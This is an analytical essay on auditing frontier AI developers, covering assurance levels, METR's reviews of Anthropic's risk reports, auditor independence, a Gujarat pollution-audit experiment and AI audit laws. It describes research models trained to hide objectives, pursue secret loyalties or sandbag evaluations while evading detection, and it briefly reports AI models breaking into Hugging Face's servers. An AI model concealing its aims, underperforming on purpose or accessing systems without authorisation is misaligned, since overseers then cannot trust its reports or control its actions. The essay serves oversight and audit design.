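At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor can notice an obvious gap between a policy and the documents, but would probably miss a dangerous ability that takes skill to draw out. The auditor also could not rule out deliberate concealment.

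At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, so it can catch carelessness or a company that reports only its favourable results. The auditor still assumes that the sampled records are typical and that the company is not actively deceptive. An auditor at AAL-3 could detect most concealment, though perhaps not a sophisticated plot to tamper with the monitoring itself. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" because it should convince even a rival government that suspects cheating.

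Audits that provide more confidence cost more. An audit is estimated to cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels, though the people who made these estimates call them very uncertain.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. Auditors can already do it, and it provides better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. For the leading developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal, since these companies have the newest and least understood systems. A leading developer could be defined as a company that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best available. Outsiders would learn much more about the company as a whole from AAL-2, and it doesn't require technology that doesn't exist yet.

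This is a reasonable compromise between cost and confidence, but it is based more on what auditors can do than on how much assurance the risks require. A company that wanted to hide a dangerous internal model could probably pass an audit at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and want companies and governments to fund research and pilots so that auditors can use the higher levels when they need them. They also warn that the quality of an audit depends on who pays and accredits the auditor.

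### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It mainly covered Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

Anthropic built its argument from eight claims. The first was that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Three more concerned the models' tendencies: known misalignment would do little harm, severe hidden misalignment that affected all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and hidden misalignment that appeared only in certain situations would also do little harm. Two concerned safeguards, such as restricting what models could reach and monitoring how staff used them. Anthropic thought these would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases, but was less confident about a model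 whose hidden misalignment affected everything it did. The last two were that the company had considered the right threats and that there was little risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model.

METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic had by then announced wider access for outside evaluators, but their engagement began before the announcement and did not include it. They therefore had less access than an auditor would normally have even at AAL-1, which includes testing the models and interviewing staff.

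The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's claims about its safeguards and the training meant to give the models good aims.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. The withheld examples added to their doubts by suggesting that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

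Anthropic could be right that the risk was low and still not have shown that its models were well aligned. This distinction will matter more as models improve. Once a model is capable of serious harm, limited ability is no longer a reason for reassurance, and the company would need much better evidence about its models' aims and its own safeguards.

The withheld examples also show what inside access can add. A careful reader of the published report could have thought the monitoring was better than it was. METR's readers still can't judge the examples for themselves, but they know that the examples counted against the company.

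Anthropic commented on the draft before publication. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the resulting changes were minor, mainly to wording and clarity, and did not affect any conclusion. Anthropic had already acknowledged some of the same problems in its own list of limitations. It accepted that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed and might recognise tests more often than it thought, and that some misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. It still judged the overall risk to be low, so it disagreed with METR less about the risk than about how well the report had supported that judgement.

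In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR used non-public material and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise the section, so METR updated its review to account for the expected changes. It published both versions, with an appendix explaining the differences, and promised another update if the revised report contained anything else that affected its opinion.

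Publishing both versions let readers see what METR had objected to and how the company responded. The updated review alone would have made the report look stronger than it was when METR first read it. The May review also shows that a company may improve its argument in response to criticism, though it is harder to establish whether the company has made its models safer.

### Looking for a hidden objective

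All of these reviews are limited as evidence because nobody knows the right answer. If METR agrees with a company that its model is safe, nobody can independently check whether both are wrong. One solution is to build a model with a known fault and see whether auditors can find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025), many of them at Anthropic, gave a chatbot a secret aim based on a weakness in how developers train chatbots. During training, a second AI system called a reward model often scores the chatbot's answers, and it may reward the wrong things. The researchers made up 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes that contained chocolate, even when it didn't belong. They trained the chatbot on documents describing the flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them and to avoid revealing what it was doing.

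The chatbot went on to exploit flaws it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggested that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, not just a collection of odd habits.

Four teams then had three days to investigate the chatbot without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it.

| Team | Access | Found the hidden objective? |
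|---|---|---|
| Three teams | Model weights and training data | Yes, all three |
| Fourth team | API only | No |

The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious material and tried prompts designed to make the chatbot reveal itself. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret, such as one that becomes active when the model processes text about reward models.

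The result fits the argument for giving auditors deeper access, but four teams are too few to prove it. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the team with only the API would be one in four. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The data may have been unusually helpful, because it contained documents about the flaws that the chatbot had learned to exploit. A real developer's data is unlikely to describe a model's hidden aim so directly.

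Later research complicates the case for white-box access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. The models did not reveal these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent then investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, perhaps because it was bad at using them.

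The agent also had more success finding the behaviour in models that had learned it from documents than in models that had learned it from examples. The chatbot in the 2025 experiment first learned its behaviour from documents, so the three teams' success may overstate how well auditors would do against other kinds of hidden fault.

Auditors may find it harder still to catch a model that hides its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which deliberately did badly under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify the deceptive models, even though it could examine all five models' internals and train them further. Black-box methods failed because the deceptive models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Methods that used the models' internals looked more promising. The second team's failure is a problem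 for audits at AAL-2, which are supposed to investigate sandbagging, and for any conclusion that a model is safe because it is not very capable. METR's agreement with Anthropic in October rested mainly on such a conclusion.

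## Keeping auditors independent and competent

An auditor with full access to a company can still soften its conclusions, perhaps without noticing. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as "auditee pays". Brundage and colleagues warn that this arrangement could reduce AI audits to "rubber stamping", which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Even evaluators who take no fees depend on developers for access to models, and sometimes for their next job.

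### How a company can influence its auditor

An auditor who hopes for more work from a client has a reason to be lenient. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, the firm ignored them.

Outsiders can check whether an auditor discloses what else it sells to the developer it audits and how much of its income that developer provides. Financial auditors often consider their independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor could easily exceed these thresholds. A firm with six clients paying equal fees and no other work would get 16.7% of its income from each.

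Access can create the same pressure even without payment. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may avoid findings that could jeopardize their access to the next model. A company can stop inviting an evaluator back if it has made no formal commitment to provide access. METR once acknowledged, in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it did not yet have such commitments from developers.

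If the evaluator publishes the terms of its contract, they are the best place to look for this kind of influence. Readers need to know about any veto or right to redact, and whether the evaluator may discuss the work at all. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so nobody can ask them whether its account is fair. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and then approved which non-public evidence METR could use, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This protects secrets, but it also lets a company keep embarrassing evidence out of the public version.

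A long record without a negative finding is another warning sign. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't show this sign, since they repeatedly criticised the company's reasoning. But an evaluator's published work may look too favourable because a company blocked the critical reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, which would make a missing report easier to notice.

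Auditors may also own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Many frontier AI experts used to work for developers and still hold shares, which they often can't sell quickly because the companies are private. Outsiders can usually find an auditor's career history online, but they depend on the auditor to disclose shareholdings.

Developers also employ many of the people an auditor needs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR's founder wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limited METR's recruiting, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Developers can influence evaluators without offering a bribe, because an evaluator who antagonises the leading developers may be giving up the best-paid jobs in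 the field. Outsiders can see when staff leave for a developer, but they can rarely tell whether the prospect of such a job affected their earlier work.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether different rules make auditors more honest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there have had to hire a certified auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for filing a false report.

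Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for a two-year package of reforms. These plants could no longer choose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and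 the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also re-checked some plants audited under the old rules. The auditors of these plants had no warning that this might happen. They had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the re-checks found that 59% were above it. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than an excellent result.

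| Measure | Old rules | Reformed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than re-checkers reported compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The reforms removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement can't be explained just by better auditors moving to those plants.

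The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants' readings. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of such extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This is probably because moderate polluters had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

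Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The study lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

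### What carries over to AI

The experiment's main lesson for AI is that auditors' honesty depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. Gujarat already had certification, rotation and penalties, yet auditors who could lose their clients still produced false reports. The regulator, the auditors and the plants had all agreed before the experiment that the reports were unreliable, but knowing this was not enough to fix the problem.

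Re-checks would be harder to use in AI. Two technicians who sample the same chimney in the same way should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests one of them made a mistake or lied. But honest AI auditors could disagree about whether a model has hidden aims, and nobody could tell who was right. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they would have a reason to settle on the conventional answer.

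A second auditor could re-check the more factual parts of an audit, such as whether the first auditor re-ran a test correctly or whether a redaction removed an important safety finding. An oversight body could also give auditors a model with a planted fault, like the chatbot with a secret aim in the 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues. The body would then know what the auditors should find, though a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one.

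The scarcity of AI evaluators is another difficulty. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and more of them wanted to join the experiment than it could use. AI evaluators are also specialised. Apollo Research mainly studies deception, for example, and SecureBio studies biological risks. Assigning one of them at random could result in an independent auditor with the wrong skills. A fairer comparison with Gujarat would be a random choice among the few groups qualified for each part of an audit.

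With so few audits, a 20% chance of a re-check would also be a weak deterrent. An auditor who did three audits a year would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of avoiding re-checks in a given year. An oversight body might need to repeat key parts of every audit, which would cost more and require the company to share confidential information with a second team.

The effect on pollution may carry over least well to AI audits, because Gujarat's dirtiest plants had reason to fear a regulator that could shut them down. An honest AI audit might change little if nobody acts on its findings.

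### Who does the work, and who pays them

Philanthropy and developers' payments fund most AI assessment organisations, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR relies on donations and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. METR says it has never taken funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although its founder once described a policy that allowed them within limits.

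METR uses a "significant" number of free tokens from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator needs access to the model it is testing, and paying full price would spend donors' money without making the access harder to withdraw. Free use for other research creates a broader dependence, because losing it would disrupt work unrelated to the audit. METR discloses the arrangement, but its confidentiality policy covers some information about its funding and relationships with developers (*How we protect confidential information* (2026)), so outsiders can't assume they know every connection.

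Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes frontier AI auditing. It accepts free API credits from frontier developers but no cash (TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026)). By its launch in January, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to support 14 staff for two years. AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* lists the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company among its donors. Unlike METR today, AVERI accepts money from AI company employees. Brundage says these employees "know where the bodies are buried", according to The Decoder. Their knowledge is useful, but they may own shares in the companies that AVERI wants others to audit.

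Auditors can also become dependent on philanthropic funders. Epoch AI's *Our funding* shows that Coefficient Giving gave the nonprofit, which measures AI progress, $22.7 million in October 2026. A foundation has no product to protect, but if one supports much of the field, a change in its priorities could close several evaluators at once.

Commercial assurance firms have more staff and longer experience of checking companies' controls, but their clients usually pay them. Fathom, another AVERI donor, interviewed several providers about this for *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said people will always suspect partiality in a "pay-for-play business", and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence called pure independence "nearly impossible" for now. Both sell evaluation services, so they were speaking against their own interest. Fathom argues that a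 good audit needs assurance firms' understanding of evidence and independence as well as AI researchers' understanding of how models fail.

Insurers are a newer source of demand for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The AI Underwriting Company has joined with AICPA, the American accountants' body, to offer a service that combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This could help a business buying an AI agent, but it covers much less than an audit of a whole frontier developer.

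Evaluators have also begun to write shared rules. Eight organisations, including METR, AVERI, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, prohibits payment that depends on the result. It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and to report limits on their access and on what they may publish. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds advice for outside evaluators from governments' AI testing bodies. Readers can compare a contract with these rules, though an evaluator can still lose work to a competitor that ignores them.

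### What "independent" means in the White House accord

As Desai argued in November 2026, the White House accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Its signatories are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, ask it to examine only a few of them, and still claim to have kept the commitment. Another could pay for a far more demanding audit and get the same credit.

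Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews. She also wants minimum qualifications, with accreditation where appropriate. Her firm, Schellman, sells such assessments, so these rules would probably bring it business and could exclude less established competitors. Her criticism is still sound, because a promise of independence means little if each company can define independence for itself.

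However, her proposals mostly leave the company free to choose and pay its auditor. Gujarat also had qualifications and formal standards for auditors. Such requirements can exclude incompetent auditors, but a competent auditor who fears losing a client may still write a favourable report.

### Remedies and their costs

Pooled funding addresses that fear most directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would select and pay the auditors. They estimate that this would raise $10 million to $50 million from each leading company. An AAL-2 audit costs roughly $1 million, so even the smaller contribution could pay for about ten. The fund would probably run short of qualified staff before it ran short of money.

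The fund would need protection from its contributors, because if the companies could set its budget or veto appointments, they would regain as a group much of the influence they had given up individually. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to provide the initial money, but an independent nonprofit to run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement would also reduce the antitrust risk when competitors pool resources.

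Brundage and colleagues consider several other payers, including regulators, large business customers and insurers. They think insurers are promising because insurers want accurate risk estimates. But insurers care mainly about losses they might have to cover, and few policies could cover a global catastrophe. They recommend no single model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they call for progress towards one by the end of 2026.

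A third party could also assign auditors without handling their payment. This would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but the developer would have to trust its secrets to people it had not chosen. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex industries should last longer than a year, while Koivula and Tlaie want auditors to rotate after a fixed period. Several years would be a reasonable compromise, provided the company can't end the assignment early because of an unwelcome finding.

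Disclosing financial ties is much cheaper and could begin immediately. It helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and auditors may disclose a serious one and carry on as before.

Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, keep some of the field's scarcest experts out of audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such connection. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Using recent employees keeps their knowledge available, but a lead auditor who relies on them for the hardest technical judgements may not be very independent in practice.

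Accreditation is better suited to fixing problems of competence. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate" and that accreditation is the first thing he would build. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification with extra certificates in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They would train academics as auditors to expand the supply, and let people without accreditation do limited technical work. A practical exam in which candidates look for planted faults would be more convincing than degrees, which Gujarat's auditors already had.

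Qualified auditors may still refuse the riskiest work if a single lawsuit could ruin them. A developer might, for example, sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover auditors as well as testers, but the paper warns against blanket immunity, which could leave nobody liable when an audited system causes harm.

Auditors also need oversight. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates bad audits and imposes fines. Congress did not require companies to change auditors periodically, although three former heads of the securities regulator supported the idea. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB makes bad audits riskier for auditors but leaves in place their main incentive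 to produce them.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much like the re-checks in Gujarat, and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. To limit political and industry influence, several governments would appoint and remove board members, and many members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The body would also need salaries high enough to compete with developers for staff and a law giving it real power. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues ask companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on audit quality, including how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

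## Making audits compulsory and enforcing them

So far, auditors have worked inside frontier developers only with the companies' consent. A company that dislikes an auditor's questions can decline the next audit, and without a law, an oversight body for auditors could do little about that. Illinois has passed the first American law requiring outside audits of these companies, though the requirement doesn't start until 2028.

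### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Its audit requirement covers "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

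From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This definition is much narrower than the scope of the audit that Brundage and colleagues designed, which would also cover harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

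The company must hire an independent third party every year to check that it is complying. A company that first qualifies after the start date gets 90 days. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract or free tokens would disqualify an auditor.

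The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the files on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention testing models or interviewing staff, though even the lowest of the four assurance levels includes both. An auditor who wanted to do either might have to persuade the company that it was necessary.

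The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. It must also explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but where possible it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

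The state gets the redacted copy too. The company must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but the Act gives officials no automatic right to read it. So when officials decide whether to investigate a company, they may have to rely on a document that the company has edited.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk and breaking the company's own framework. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The maximum first fine is also about the estimated cost of an audit at the second assurance level, so a company that skipped its first audit might lose little money, though it would still have to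 explain why it had no report to publish.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is strict. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. In July, OpenAI's models alarmed the industry by breaking into Hugging Face's servers, although nobody was hurt. A similar break-in would probably meet the Illinois definition only if the models had also deceived their developer to get around its controls. The voluntary SAFE scheme would require a report of any such unauthorised access.

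### Checking a company against its own framework

The main weakness of the Illinois audit is that the company writes the framework. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as how the company sets danger thresholds, secures its weights and manages risks from models it uses internally. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The Act does not state how much risk is acceptable or which safeguards are good enough.

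Suppose one developer promises to delay a release if a model gives novices any significant help with a biological weapon, and another promises a delay only if the model can guide novices through every step. Each then releases a model that gives significant but incomplete help. The first has broken its framework and could be fined, while the second has complied. An auditor could accurately report both results, and a reader comparing them might conclude that the second company was safer.

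A company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, though it has to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The Future of Life Institute found that four of the largest developers had already weakened or dropped pledges to pause. If penalties make strict promises more expensive to break, other companies may prefer vaguer ones.

Supporters have mostly defended the law as a beginning. Advocates called the bill only a first step, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said it would set "clear expectations for transparency, accountability and public safety" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). At the signing, Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass a similar law, the Daily Herald reported. These are good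 reasons to pass an imperfect law, but they don't answer the objection that a weak framework is easy to comply with.

The Illinois auditor can see whether a company follows its framework, while outsiders such as SaferAI can only read the framework and judge whether it is strict. For example, critics and OpenAI disagreed about whether the company had put the required safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have established which safeguards existed and how staff understood the rule at the time. The law also requires frameworks to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, so better standards could gradually make the audits more demanding.

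### California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois copied most of the two laws' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But neither state has an equivalent to the Illinois audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out. California requires a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

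The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring tests of the models themselves. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any model that poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could seriously affect society as a whole. The developer can skip this if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer makes a reasonable effort to find qualified evaluators and fails. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few people are qualified.

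Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. However, the code is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds developers whether they sign or not.

| Rules | Outside check | Legal force | Key date | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None required | Binding | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | None required | Binding | Takes effect January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
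| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance | Binding | Audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Voluntary code under a binding law | AI Act allows fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Assessment of the company's controls | Voluntary | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | None |

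Only the European penalty rises with the company's turnover. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

### Which companies and models the law covers

The amount of computation used in training is a convenient threshold because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same computing power.

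Whether the Illinois law covers a model also depends on the total computation used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material modification. If the first run took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later training took 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. A developer that counted only the first run would wrongly conclude that the model was exempt. Some Claude models that seem below the threshold could be above it if Kaplan's figures leave out later training.

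The Act doesn't mention the computing a developer uses on another model to produce training material. A company could train a very large model, train a smaller one on its answers, and possibly count only the smaller model's training. The smaller model might then be exempt even though it learned many of its abilities from a model that wasn't exempt.

Anthropic earns far more than $500 million a year, so it will need an audit if it has trained even one model above the threshold. Kaplan's word "most" suggests that it has. But the auditor checks compliance with the company's framework, which will have to cover only models above the threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 could therefore fall outside the audit if their total training compute, including later training, stays below 10²⁶ operations. The Act encourages but does not require companies to report serious incidents involving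 models below the threshold.

A startup could raise several billion dollars, have hardly any customers, train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and earn $40 million. It would be a frontier developer under the Act, so it would have to publish basic facts about the model on release, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But its revenue would be too low for it to need a framework or an audit. The Act's main penalties also apply only to large developers, so the startup would not face them for ignoring its other duties.

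The revenue threshold protects small firms from the cost of audits, but it is based on sales, and a model used only in-house may generate none. The Act counts the revenue of affiliates, so a startup controlled by a large company could still meet the threshold.

These gaps could widen before the first audits. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2028 and no longer exceed the threshold. Lowering the threshold would help for a while. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure, and the European Commission can also designate models below that. Legislators could instead define the frontier by ability, as Brundage and colleagues do, counting systems no more than a year behind the best. That would match the risk better, but companies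 and regulators would have to agree on how to measure ability, and a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had trained the model.

### New York City's hiring audits

An audit law can also fail because companies can easily decide that it doesn't apply to them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and post a summary of the results. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found posted audits from only 18, or 4.6%.

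The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or has concluded that it is exempt.

The Illinois law has clearer criteria and far fewer companies to watch, so a missing audit should be much easier to notice. But developers also hold the evidence about whether the law covers them. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of how much computing Anthropic used had typically been too high, so outsiders could easily be wrong about which models exceed the threshold. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement, mainly about their ownership and contact details, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. A developer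 that believed its models were below the threshold would not file, and the Act does not require it to show its calculation.

Illinois could reduce this problem by asking every developer above the revenue threshold to declare the total computing used for its largest model, including later training. An auditor could then check the figure against the company's hardware records. This would be much cheaper than a full audit, and the state would learn which developers needed one.

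### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 agreed to let outsiders assess them sooner than Illinois requires. The accord says companies should have internal controls on their models' abilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and an independent board committee to oversee everything. The controls should cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and "ensure that their models do not hack" or enter systems in unintended ways, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

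The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced the following ones, as Stan reported:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
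| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

These commitments are voluntary. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino noted that it creates no regulatory requirements, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty under it. The last commitment is worded even more weakly. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

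The announced deadlines don't specify when auditors must start or finish their work, or when the results must be published. Under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee. A company could therefore hire an auditor in December, receive a critical report the following summer, and show it to nobody outside the company.

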